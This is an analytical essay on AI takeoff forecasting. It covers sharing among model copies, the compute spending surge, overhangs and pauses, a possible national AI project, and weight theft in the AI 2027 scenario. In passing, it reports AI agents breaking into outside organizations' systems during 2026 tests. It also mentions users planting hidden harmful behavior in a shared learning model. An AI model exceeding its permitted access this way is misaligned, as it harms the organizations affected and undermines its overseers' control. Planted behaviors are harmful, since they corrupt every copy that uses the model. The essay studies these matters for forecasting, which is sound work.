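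Merging thousands of skills is harder than merging a few, because the interference accumulates. If each other copy's change disturbs the merged model's answer by 1% of the effect of copy 1's own training, in a random direction, the disturbances add up in proportion to the square root of their number. The changes from 10,000 copies would then disturb the answer by about as much as copy 1's training changed it. Real networks are not simple weighted sums, so the changes can also interact in other ways. Better merging methods can reduce the interference, but merging thousands of skills is much less certain to work than training one model on all the records.

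Keeping the copies separate would also take more compute. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 uses its chips efficiently only when it produces more than about 2,400 streams of text at once from the same weights. A user running a personal version might need over 100 times as much compute. A company with 10,000 AI researchers would waste much of its hardware if each had its own weights, so it has good reason to run one common model and give the copies different notes.

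### What sharing does to the forecast

Sharing bears most directly on the parallelization penalty, the exponent *λ* that discounts workers who work at the same time. If *N* copies yield *N*^*λ* times the research effort of one, a small increase in *λ* matters more as the workforce grows:

| Copies | Effort at *λ* = 0.5 | Effort at *λ* = 0.6 | Gain from the higher *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 1.6 times |
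| 10,000 | 100 | about 250 | 2.5 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 4,000 | 4 times |

If all copies could learn of a failed experiment within minutes, fewer would repeat it, and *λ* should be higher than it is for people.

A fixed supply of chips reduces the gain. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, labor has a share of one half, so 10,000 copies speed up software research by a factor of only 10 at a *λ* of 0.5 and 16 at 0.6. Even so, *λ* affects whether progress accelerates. With their other median values, a *λ* of 0.5 gives an *r* of 1, so growth stays exponential. At 0.7, the pace doubles after 10 doublings of software, compared with 20 at their median of 0.6.

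None of the experiments measures *λ* for research. Weng and colleagues' agents shared in groups of two, and the Minecraft agents in groups of three. If sharing makes each worker twice as productive, whatever the size of the group, it is like doubling the workforce, which multiplies effort by 1.4 at a *λ* of 0.5. Sharing raises *λ* only if its benefit grows with the number of copies. A company could test this by giving 10, 100 and 1,000 copies the same research problem, with and without sharing, and comparing their rates of progress.

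The AI Futures Model also has no term for experience, so the simulated AI's research taste does not depend on how many experiments its copies have run. The AI Futures Project says the model implicitly assumes that progress on data is proportional to progress on algorithms. But pooled experience would grow with the number of copies at work, which could rise much faster than algorithms improve. To add this effect, a modeler would need to know how much a day of research by one copy improves the AI model they all share. The robot results do not help much, because they come from a few fixed tasks with clear outcomes.

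### Shared blind spots and the cost of reading

Copies can't share an idea that none of them would have. Patel counts fewer than five prominent AI minds today, and describes them as quite similar because they trained on roughly the same data. Copies of a single model are even more alike. If they tend to propose the same experiments, *λ* could be lower for AIs than for people. With a *λ* of 0.4, 10,000 copies would give only about 40 times the effort of one.

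Patel expects continual learning to make AIs more varied because they will have different experiences. Pooling the experience of all of one company's copies in a single model would remove that variety. Choosing unusual parent agents, as Weng and colleagues do, is one way to preserve some of it, since agents can share records while still developing in different directions.

Sharing what one copy learns spreads mistakes as easily as skills. If a common model or skill file contains a misreading of an experiment, it misleads every copy, whereas a human researcher who makes the same mistake may mislead only a few colleagues. Patel worries that users could also plant a hidden harmful behavior in a model that learns from all of them. The Minecraft system attached a record of successes and failures to each program and let only the program's author change it. In the robot system, people judged every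 attempt. Research results are harder to check, and a false lesson about how to train large models might persist until the next large training run.

Sharing also uses compute that could go to research. The Minecraft agents with the full knowledge system processed about 4.2 times as much text as agents with no lasting memory, and their runs took about 1.6 times as long. This overhead could grow quickly with the number of copies. If 10,000 copies each write one page a day and read everyone else's, each must read about 10,000 pages a day, or about 5 million words. The largest context windows Transformer describes hold only about 2 million tokens.

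Merged summaries would shorten the reading but lose details that some copies need. Training the shared model on the records avoids most of the reading, because one training run gives the lessons to every copy. But the copies have to wait for the training to finish, and the chips used for it can't run experiments in the meantime.

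## The AI spending surge of 2023 to 2026 and unused computing power

Retraining, experiments and shared learning all compete for the same chips, so a company that suddenly had far more chips could speed up all three. It could buy new chips or move chips it already has from other work into one training run. The FTM includes both options but assumes each grows at a steady rate. Spending has since grown much faster than the model assumed, and a company could reassign its existing chips within months.

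### The wake-up

Davidson expects investment in AI to speed up once governments, militaries and technology companies grasp what AI could be worth, a moment he calls the wake-up. In the FTM, the wake-up comes when AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. Davidson estimates that automating 20% of tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year, so automating 6% would be worth about $3 trillion. According to Astral Codex Ten's description of the model, only a few risk-seeking investors pay for the computing power behind large training runs before the wake-up.

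Afterwards, the people and equipment in hardware research grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the software research workforce grows by 25% instead of 20%. Chip spending also starts to double every three years, as in his toy calculation, and the largest run's share of the chips starts to rise rapidly.

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) describes numbers like these as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". For chip spending, he looked at the revenue of the chip manufacturer TSMC, the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory, and the growth of weapons production in the Second World War. He settled on growth of 22% a year and said he would be surprised by anything below 10% or above 40%.

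He also capped world spending on AI chips at 10% of world output, or about $10 trillion a year. He reasoned that wages are now about 60% of output, and that chips doing the same work might account for a smaller share. He capped a single training run at about 10% of the computation the world's chips do in a year, for example 30% of all chips for four months. Together these limits produce the ceiling on spending for one run, 1% of world GDP.

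The growth rate of the largest run's share is less clear, because Davidson gives two different figures. The summary on Open Philanthropy's website says that the share will grow about threefold a year, but gives the rate as 72%. Davidson's growth rates are instantaneous, so 72% means a factor of e^0.72, or about 2.05 a year. The full report has the same inconsistency. Its discussion of scaling arrives at a tenfold increase every two years, which is a rate of about 110%, or threefold a year, but its totals use 75%, or about 2.1 times a year. The share therefore takes about two years to grow tenfold at the faster rate and three at the slower one. Davidson uses three years in his arithmetic for small effective FLOP gaps. He also thought it conceivable that the share could rise a hundredfold in one year, or only tenfold in four.

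### Spending since 2023

Davidson published the model in January 2023, before the surge began. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77% from about $410 billion in 2025. In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its own to between $195 billion and $205 billion. At 77% growth a year, spending doubles in under 15 months instead of three years.

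This overstates the difference, because capital spending also pays for buildings, power and ordinary cloud services. Davidson's figure is meant to follow the number of chips and ignores rising prices. Nvidia's sales are a closer comparison. Davidson guessed that the whole market for AI chips was worth about $20 billion a year when he wrote the report. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's data-center business had taken in $89 billion in one quarter, a rate of about $356 billion a year. That is about 18 times Davidson's estimate after roughly four years, whereas doubling every three years would have multiplied it by about two and a half. Some of the increase comes from higher prices and sales of networking equipment.

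The models were much closer on the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI's trend data, spending on these runs grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year, while algorithms become about three times as efficient. The table compares these rates with those the FTM assumes after the wake-up.

| Quantity | FTM after the wake-up | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI chips | 1.25 times a year | about 1.8 to 2 times a year |
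| Spending on the largest training run | 2.6 to 3.7 times a year | about 2.5 times a year |
| Largest run's share of the world's chips | 2.1 to 3 times a year | about 1.3 to 2 times a year |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.4 times a year | about 3 times a year |

The share's figure in the last column, about 1.3, is a rough calculation that divides 2.5 by the growth of chip spending. Comparing two particular models gives a higher number. Google's PaLM, which Davidson took as the largest run of 2022, cost about $10 million, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million roughly three years later. The cost rose by a factor of about 3.4 a year, so the share would have nearly doubled each year.

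The FTM was therefore too slow in two respects. Companies started spending heavily before AI had visibly automated 6% of any kind of work, and the total stock of chips grew far faster than Davidson thought likely. His report did say that impressive demonstrations would probably trigger the wake-up long before AI produced much income. The model still ties the wake-up to what AI can do, and nobody has measured whether AI could readily automate 6% of tasks in 2023, or can now.

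Faster growth in chip spending shortens takeoff if it lasts. In Davidson's toy calculation, replacing the 22% annual growth in world chip spending with the recent 77% raises the pace from 0.4 OOM a year to about 0.55. The 3 OOM that remain after the share has reached its ceiling would then take about five and a half years instead of eight. But at 77% a year, spending would grow from $725 billion to Davidson's $10 trillion limit in less than five years. The surge can therefore speed up a takeoff that starts soon, but it would have little effect on one that starts in the 2030s.

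Newer models have corrected only part of this. With Epoch AI's faster growth rates for computing power and algorithms, the FTM's central date for full automation moves from 2040 to late 2034. The AI Futures Model dates from December 2025, so its modelers could see most of the surge when they chose its fixed path for computing power.

Epoch AI went further with its GATE model, in which automation raises output and frees more resources for investment in AI, so a fast advance increases spending. Epoch AI stresses that the results depend on the model's assumptions and are not its forecasts. Davidson has called the lack of such a link a significant weakness of the FTM, which assumes that investment will rise after the wake-up without modeling whether it would be profitable. If AI companies could not capture enough of the value they create, they might be unable to raise the money for training runs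 much above $5 billion, and takeoff would be slower.

The FTM also omits any sudden jump in spending at the wake-up, when only growth rates change. Davidson thinks a one-time doubling of spending on hardware research is plausible, though he doubts that the field could use so much money well. People can change fields quickly when a cause seems urgent. The number of scientific papers about COVID-19 grew almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020, although Davidson doubts that the newcomers contributed as much as the existing experts. Chip design would respond more slowly, because progress depends on cumulative research. If annual research spending switched from 5% growth to 17%, cumulative spending would take about eight years to reach even 10% annual growth.

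### Chips that a company already has

An overhang is a stock of unused resources that can make progress jump when someone uses them. AI companies have one because their largest training runs take up only a small part of their computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, so GPT-4.5's $400 million training run took about 6% of that. This fits the 90-to-10 split between experiments and final training runs that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

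A training run ten times as large as GPT-4.5's would have cost OpenAI $4 billion, or 57% of its computing for the year, equivalent to using all its chips for just under seven months. In the FTM, the same tenfold increase in the share of computing used for one training run takes two to three years.

The gain would be smaller than that comparison suggests. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year anyway, so a company that spent seven months on the run would be about five months ahead of the trend. During the run, it would have no chips for experiments or paying users, and its next algorithms would arrive later. At the 0.4 OOM a year in Davidson's toy calculation, the same run would equal two and a half years of progress, and the sacrifice would look far more worthwhile. A company might also accept the loss if it believed the next model could automate its research.

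The length of a training run limits the size of the overhang. Three months on all of OpenAI's 2024 chips would have allowed a run about four times as large as GPT-4.5's, and nine months would have allowed one about thirteen times as large. Epoch AI finds economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months, and expects leading models to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so companies are already using up this part of the overhang. Once runs reach about nine months, companies will need to use more chips at once to keep training compute growing as fast.

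Connecting the chips is another obstacle. A company's chips may be in many places and have different designs, and Davidson expects spreading one training run over far more of them to be harder than in the past. He calls his estimate of how long this would take a wild guess.

Whether fast reassignment shortens takeoff depends on the size of the effective FLOP gap. With a gap of 4 OOM, the toy calculation gives the same total time whether the share rises over three years or three months, unless getting better AI earlier also speeds up research. If the gap is 1 OOM, reassignment could close it in a single run, whereas the FTM's steady growth would take more than a year.

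In Davidson's fastest scenario, the gap is 2 OOM or less and there is room to increase training compute by 2 OOM or more. One large company makes a deal with TSMC or Nvidia for most of a year's output, trains a model with 100 times as much compute as any before it, and crosses the whole gap. A government could try something similar by pooling several companies' chips in a wartime-scale national project.

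### Chips that wait for algorithms

The other kind of overhang builds up when the world has plenty of chips but lacks the method that would make the best use of them. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes this as a possible cause of a jump just after AI reaches human level. If far more hardware exists than the first such AI needs, its developers could copy it cheaply, run it faster or immediately scale it up.

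Davidson's report cites an estimate by Drew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that the world's discrete graphics chips could have done about 2×10^28 FLOP in 2022 if they ran all year. Davidson's middle estimate for the human brain is 10^15 FLOP a second, or about 3×10^22 a year. Those chips could therefore have run about 630,000 AIs that each needed as much computation as a brain. A stock twenty times as large could run about 13 million. Davidson warns that Lohn's totals could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the figure for the brain is at least as uncertain.

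The spending surge makes this overhang larger. If language models reach human level mainly through larger training runs, companies will use the new chips as they arrive and leave no great surplus. But if Byrnes is right that a different algorithm will reach human level with little compute, every chip bought for language models will be available to run copies of that algorithm. More chips would then mean a faster takeoff, even though they did nothing to bring the discovery closer.

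### The pauses of 2026

A pause in training could create the same kind of overhang if companies kept buying chips. The table shows how much more computing power the first run after a pause could use than the last run before it. The middle column uses the FTM's growth in spending, and the right-hand column assumes spending doubles each year. Both assume FLOP per dollar doubles every three years.

| Length of pause | Growth as in the FTM | Growth as in recent years |
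|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.05 times | 1.1 times |
| One year | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| Three years | 4 times | 16 times |

Training runs would have grown over the same period without a pause. The danger is that companies might fit three years of growth into the first few months after a pause ends.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside organizations' systems during tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Later in September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company paused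 its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

These pauses probably created very little overhang. If they total about six weeks, the table implies 5 to 10% more computing power, or about 0.05 OOM at most. They also covered only particular kinds of training at two companies, which could use the chips for other work, and competitors kept training. The pauses are more likely to have created a small backlog of ideas, because researchers who cannot start a large run can still test improvements in small experiments and include several in the next run.

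### Whether pauses make takeoff faster

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* argues that a longer pause could make the later takeoff more dangerous. The model treats AI capability as the sum of the logarithms of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Each factor starts with a fixed amount of room for improvement, and takeoff begins when the total reaches a level equivalent to 10^36 FLOP.

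Because that level is fixed, if software improved less before takeoff, investment and hardware must have made up the difference. That leaves more room to improve software once takeoff begins. Software is the part that AI researchers can improve fastest, so the fastest stretch of takeoff becomes faster.

A second effect is that a company can run more copies of its AI after training. If investment in a training run rises a hundredfold, the model assumes that the company trains an AI ten times as large on ten times as much data. Each copy then needs about ten times the computing power, so a computer a hundred times as large can run about ten times as many copies. The model takes the square root of that increase to account for some duplicated work, so software research goes about three times as fast.

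To show the size of these effects, the model's author simulates companies using up the room for investment three times as fast before takeoff. This raises the peak speed of takeoff from 25.5 to 28 OOM a year without the second effect, and from 24 to 52 with it. The author says that the direction matters more than the numbers and that a pause in software research would have similar consequences, but the published simulations change only investment. The author also says that the whole exercise took 33 hours and may be wrong in important ways.

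Much of the result follows from the assumptions. The model assumes that improvement after takeoff begins is 100 times as fast as before, adjusted for delays, and that number is arbitrary. It also doesn't cover a pause in chip purchases as well as software, which would leave much less to catch up on. When the author raised spending growth in the FTM, takeoff became faster, as the argument predicts, but the author does not regard this as confirmation.

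A reply posted under the model argues for spending early. The model treats the room for investment as fixed, but that room keeps growing as the world produces more chips, doubling every couple of years. Enlarging training runs now therefore gives the overhang less time to build up. Davidson similarly concludes in his report that the only sure way to prevent a sudden hundredfold increase during takeoff is to make it before takeoff starts. He does not recommend this, because larger runs today could bring on the wake-up and shorten the time for safety work by many years.

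Another reply is that technical limits set the speed of takeoff only if nobody controls it. Governments that could enforce a pause might also be able to make companies restart slowly, in which case the extra chips would not matter much.

AI Impacts looked in 2023 for technologies that had quickly returned to their earlier trend after an interruption and found no clear example, so there is little historical support for the fear of rapid catch-up. The nearest case in its data on sudden jumps is probably the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The *Daily Mail* offered a prize for the flight in 1913 and suspended it during the First World War, while military airplanes kept improving. Two British pilots won it in 1919, soon after the contest reopened. But the first crossing would have been a large jump in speed whenever it happened, so the war may have changed only the date. AI could also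 differ from these technologies because a company can copy finished software onto idle chips immediately, whereas a fleet of airplanes takes time to build.

The argument for spending early also assumes that the money goes into larger training runs. So far, much of it has gone into chips for other uses. In 2022, Davidson estimated that the largest run could grow by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOM) before it reached its maximum share of the world's chips, and he expected this room to shrink to 1 or 2 OOM by 2030. If the largest run's share has grown by a factor of 1.3 to 2 each year, the room has shrunk by only 0.4 to 1.2 OOM, which leaves roughly 2 to 3.5 OOM.

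## A wartime-scale national AI project

A government could combine several companies' chips in one training run, which no single company can do. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build human-level AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a case for government involvement on the grounds that spies and saboteurs can get into private laboratories too easily.

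Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculated for Epoch AI how much computing power such a project could use. In their definition, the US government starts the project, pools most of the private sector's AI chips, and spends as large a share of the economy on computing as it spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program at their peaks. They do not recommend or predict such a project.

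### What an Apollo-scale budget would buy

The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, which would be about $122 billion a year now. NASA's budget peaked at about 0.8% of GDP during Apollo, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho use the larger amount and assume three years of spending:

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of hardware | 80% of the money buys hardware, and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much each year | equal to $779 billion at 2025 prices |
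| Computing speed | 2.2×10^10 FLOP a second per dollar, at 16-bit precision | 1.7×10^22 FLOP a second |
| Length of the run | 100 days | 1.5×10^29 FLOP |
| Losses and precision | 40% utilization, and 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed | 1.2×10^29 FLOP |

This is about 5,700 times GPT-4's training compute. Berg and Ho got a similar figure from Nvidia's sales. They valued the AI training hardware already in the US at $99 billion and expected buyers to add about $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027, the total would equal about 27 million H100s. With the same assumptions about utilization and precision, running them all for 100 days would give about 2×10^29 FLOP, Berg and Ho's main estimate. The largest training run at the time, for xAI's Grok 3, had used about 4×10^26 FLOP, about 1/500 as much.

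The chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City's average of 5.7. US companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, much of it for data centers. Berg and Ho think the government could give the project priority under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry. The government could also take power from existing plants near data centers under construction in Texas and Pennsylvania. This would take a few percent of either state's capacity.

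The power estimate may be too low because it assumes that chips at 40% utilization draw only 40% of their full power. Chips waiting for data still use a lot of electricity. If every chip drew full power, the project would need about 18.5 gigawatts.

Berg and Ho conclude that the project would bring forward the growth of training runs by about two years. One can check this by extending the trend from GPT-4, released in March 2023. Epoch AI had earlier assumed that training compute would grow fourfold a year, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts recent growth at about 4.5 times a year. At these rates, a run of 2×10^29 FLOP would arrive between spring and late 2029, 1.3 to 1.9 years after the end of 2027.

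### The same calculation in late 2026

Private spending has since passed Apollo's peak share of GDP, which was 0.8%. TD Economics puts US defense spending at just over $1 trillion, or 3.3% of GDP, which implies that 0.8% of GDP is about $244 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, about 2.4% of GDP and three times Apollo's peak share, although some of that pays for buildings and foreign data centers. If the government added $244 billion, the total would rise by only a third, or 0.13 orders of magnitude. At the recent pace of effective compute growth, that is about a month and a half of progress.

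Nvidia's data-center sales are running at about $356 billion a year. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, as Berg and Ho assume, one year of those sales comes to about 10 million H100 equivalents. Those chips could do about 7×10^28 FLOP in 100 days, more than half the table's figure for three years of Apollo-scale spending. The real number may be lower because strong demand has raised prices, and some of the chips go to other countries. But if US buyers take two thirds of the sales, they already spend about the $230 billion a year that Berg and Ho projected.

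Even in 2025, Berg and Ho noted that an Apollo-scale budget would roughly match what companies were going to spend anyway. Nearly all of the two-year gain therefore comes from concentrating the chips in one run. They estimate that consolidation under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, which alone would gain about one year. The rest comes from giving a single run a much larger share of the chips than companies do today.

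### War production from 1939 to 1945

Berg and Ho use the Second World War as their example, when the US expanded its arms industry very quickly. According to Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, munitions output grew 20 to 45% a year in most of the countries that fought and as much as 80% in the US, although the US started from a much lower base relative to its economy. These are continuous rates, so at 80%, output more than doubles every year.

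Shipbuilding also sped up. The first Liberty ships, cargo ships of a standard design, took around eight months each to build in 1941, and by 1943 the average was about six weeks.

The US was close to full employment when it entered World War II, so it could not expand production simply by hiring idle workers. In *Government Purchases and Plant-Level Productivity*, Ilzetzki (2020) found that government orders made aircraft plants more productive. Plants with spare capacity used more of it, but productivity also grew in many plants with little to spare. Large, steady orders might similarly push chip factories to produce more with the equipment they have.

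The growth came after a long period of preparation. The think tank CSBA's *Arsenal in Transition* calls the 27 months between prewar planning and the war itself, from September 1939 to December 1941, the "Defense Period". Much of the later growth came from refitting existing factories, and Davidson doubts that ordinary factories could be refitted to make advanced chips.

The wartime economy may also be a poor guide to other times. *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field 2018) argues that the mix of goods and the implicit prices of those years were unique, so mass production of ships and aircraft mattered little for the postwar economy. Arms production is still slow to expand. CSIS's *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?* reports that several critical munitions take more than three years to deliver.

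### How much mobilization the FTM already contains

The FTM's 22% growth in chip spending is already based partly on wartime growth. Davidson took 20 to 30% from wartime munitions, after allowing for the complexity of chips, and averaged it with lower ranges for TSMC's revenue and factory construction. Without munitions, the average would be about 20%.

Government programs also influenced the FTM's 17% growth rate for hardware research. Davidson looked at US defense research, which grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research, which grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966. Space research started small, but at that rate it became about 75 times as large in 12 years. Because the 17% rate partly reflects such programs, a modeler who added a separate term for an Apollo-style effort would count part of its effect twice.

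The FTM leaves out a mobilization faster than these averages. The recent 77% annual growth in the four companies' spending is about 57% in continuous terms, faster than munitions output grew in most countries during the war but slower than the American peak of 80%. If chip spending grew at 80%, the pace in Davidson's toy calculation would rise from 0.4 to about 0.65 OOM a year. Starting from $725 billion, spending would reach his $10 trillion limit in a little over three years, and the pace would then fall to about 0.3 OOM a year. Takeoff would take about six years instead of eight.

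### Factories, suppliers and skilled workers

Even that requires chip output to grow as fast as American munitions output did in wartime, which is unlikely. A government that ordered a new factory in early 2027 would get no chips from it until 2029 at the earliest, and a takeoff could be over by then. More money would mostly raise the price of the chips existing factories can make.

Advanced chips also come from very few companies, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Berg and Ho point out that a war over Taiwan could both prompt a national project and cut off the chips it needs.

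Skilled labor limits growth too. TSMC's revenue grew by 29% a year from 2019 to 2021, but its workforce grew by only about 8%. Davidson doubts that any company could keep raising output by 30% a year without hiring much faster. But he thinks chip research could attract people from finance, physics and materials science, so the field might double every three or four years.

Power matters less for a single run than for continued growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models how an economy would grow after AI and robots automated all work, and finds that energy production could not double within the first two years even if people reinvested everything. A mobilization before full automation would presumably expand energy production more slowly.

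*What It Takes to Mobilize for War* (Harrison, 2026) lists economic strength, workforce, industrial capacity and political will as the foundations of mobilization, any of which can become the bottleneck. For AI in 2026, the US has plenty of money but is short of factories and perhaps political will.

### Pooling the chips that exist

A state could avoid most of these limits by taking over chips that companies already own, since pooling them needs no new factories. Berg and Ho's four- or fivefold increase equals 0.6 to 0.7 OOM. That is seven or eight months of progress in effective compute at the recent pace, or about a year and a half at the slower pace of Davidson's toy calculation. Berg and Ho give a year because they count only growth in physical computation, while effective compute also grows through software.

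In the FTM, the largest run's share of the world's chips grows two- to threefold a year after the wake-up, so a fivefold increase takes about a year and a half to two years. Pooling American AI chips could achieve the same increase in months. It could also allow a run larger than the FTM's cap, which is about 10% of the world's yearly computation. Running every American AI chip for 100 days would use 27% of the computation those chips can do in a year. That would exceed the cap if the US has more than about 37% of the world's AI chips, as it almost certainly does.

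Such a run would stop all other AI work in the country for more than three months. A government would more likely leave most chips for customers, hospitals and research. If the project used 30% of the country's chips, the run would be 6×10^28 FLOP, and the gain would fall from about two years to a little over one.

Berg and Ho do not count a merger's effect on research. A merged project would have more researchers and more experiment compute than any of its members. If both rose four- to fivefold, software research would be 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast, according to Davidson and Houlden's equation with its median parallelization penalty of 0.6. Since software provides half of the OOM gained each year, this would add 0.65 to 0.8 OOM in the first year, as much as the one-time gain in training compute. The estimate is an upper limit because companies already learn a lot from one another's papers,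 products and former employees. The AI Futures Model follows a single company and has no term for such a merger.

The transition would also take time, because connecting several companies' chips would be even harder than connecting one company's. Berg and Ho also warn that a training run hundreds of times larger than any before it would need test runs first. They note that GPT-4.5's training took longer than expected even at a much smaller scale.

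### What governments are doing in late 2026

The program closest in name to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). It funds scientists who use AI rather than trying to build the most capable AI itself. It had 297 projects in its first year (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The October awards provided $159 million for projects and $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026).

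FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission and companies have committed $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to models. Even if spent in one year, this money would equal about 6% of the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending, scaled to today's economy. Both houses of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and the mission's director, Darío Gil, said a funding shortage was limiting its impact.

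The government's dealings with AI companies are also voluntary. In September 2026, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations among the companies' promises. The accord gives the government no control over the companies' chips or staff. In October, President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's reported charter also proposes examining whether to require companies to tell the government about security breaches.

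Trump opposes slowing AI down. The Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports his view that nobody can put a brake on its development, and that he and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed on the need for safety measures. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) describes the talks that followed from their summit. These talks could reduce the pressure to mobilize, but they commit neither country to limits.

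China's state programs are aimed more directly at industry. The government launched the third phase of its national chip fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and its 2025 "AI Plus" plan promotes the use of AI across the economy. Even if China spent all of the 344 billion yuan in one year, the spending as a share of China's GDP would be well below the Manhattan Project's yearly share of US GDP.

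These programs fall short of a mobilization because neither government has publicly taken over companies' chips or moved their researchers into a single project, and the largest sums still come from private companies. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* that Washington would begin to consider an AI Manhattan Project around 2026 or 2027. That could still happen. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts most of his premises about AI's progress and military importance but disputes that a government takeover must follow.

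### Whether state control would slow research

A government takeover could also slow AI progress. Researchers would need security clearances, which can take months. Foreign citizens generally cannot get them, and many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens. Others might refuse to work on a military project or leave for better pay. Secrecy would stop those who stayed from publishing and might stop teams inside the project from talking to each other.

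These losses could cancel the benefit of pooling. If reorganization stopped all progress for six months, the project would lose about 0.5 OOM at the recent pace, most of the 0.6 to 0.7 OOM it gains from pooling. If chips kept arriving and only software research stopped, the loss would be about half as large.

With Davidson and Houlden's median values, permanently losing half of a workforce of equally skilled researchers slows software research by only about a fifth, because research also depends heavily on compute and the remaining researchers duplicate less of each other's work. But the people who leave may be the best researchers. In the AI Futures Model, research effort is proportional to research taste, so if average taste fell by a third, research would slow by a third.

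CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* takes the opposite view of secrecy, arguing that the Army helped the original project by building and guarding the secret sites where its scientists worked. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, scientists from different groups could discuss their work fairly freely inside the site. A secure AI project could work the same way, although it would have to move people who already have jobs, homes and large shareholdings elsewhere.

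Which effect is larger probably depends on when the state takes over. Before AI can automate research, a project depends on people who can leave. Once it can, the state would lose little by taking over and would gain the chips to run more copies of the AI, which need no clearances and cannot resign. Compartments could still slow the copies, because a group that could not see another's results would repeat some of its experiments.

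## Stolen, leaked and copied models

Governments and companies guard their AI work partly because a finished model is easy to copy. The weights of a frontier model fit in a file of several terabytes, and anyone who has the file can run as many copies as their chips allow without paying for the training.

A rival can steal a model's weights, download leaked weights, or imitate the model by distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's outputs. All three help the rival, but they shorten takeoff only if they also make the most advanced AI improve faster.

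### The theft in *AI 2027*

The most detailed account of such a theft is the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, in which the leading American company is OpenBrain and the leading Chinese one is DeepCent. In mid-2026, the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research into a collective led by DeepCent, which is about six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence already collects OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets, but it thinks it may be able to steal the weights only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders must therefore choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one.

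In the AI 2027 scenario, China waits for a stronger model before stealing one from OpenBrain. By January 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2, which is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments and has the research taste of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. China steals its weights in February, and OpenBrain's monitoring detects the transfer.

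In the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent has the best AI researcher in the world but only about half of OpenBrain's compute. Its chips are worse on average and are of mixed types that are hard to connect, so they spend more time idle. DeepCent gives this problem to Agent-2, and within about a month its chip utilization is only slightly below the American level.

The US government responds by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. They close most of the company's external connections but keep the fast links between the data centers that train its models, because restricting those would slow research too much. The President also authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because China has cut its main AI site off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

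Meanwhile OpenBrain keeps improving its AI, and in March it has Agent-3, so the stolen model is the best in the world for only about a month. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, estimates how many times as fast each company's algorithmic progress is as it would be without AI:

| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent | DeepCent's speed-up as a share of OpenBrain's |
|---|---|---|---|
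| December 2026 | 2 times | 1.5 times | 75% |
| April 2027 | 5 times | 4 times | 80% |
| August 2027 | 25 times | 10 times | 40% |
| December 2027 | 1,000 times | 200 times | 20% |

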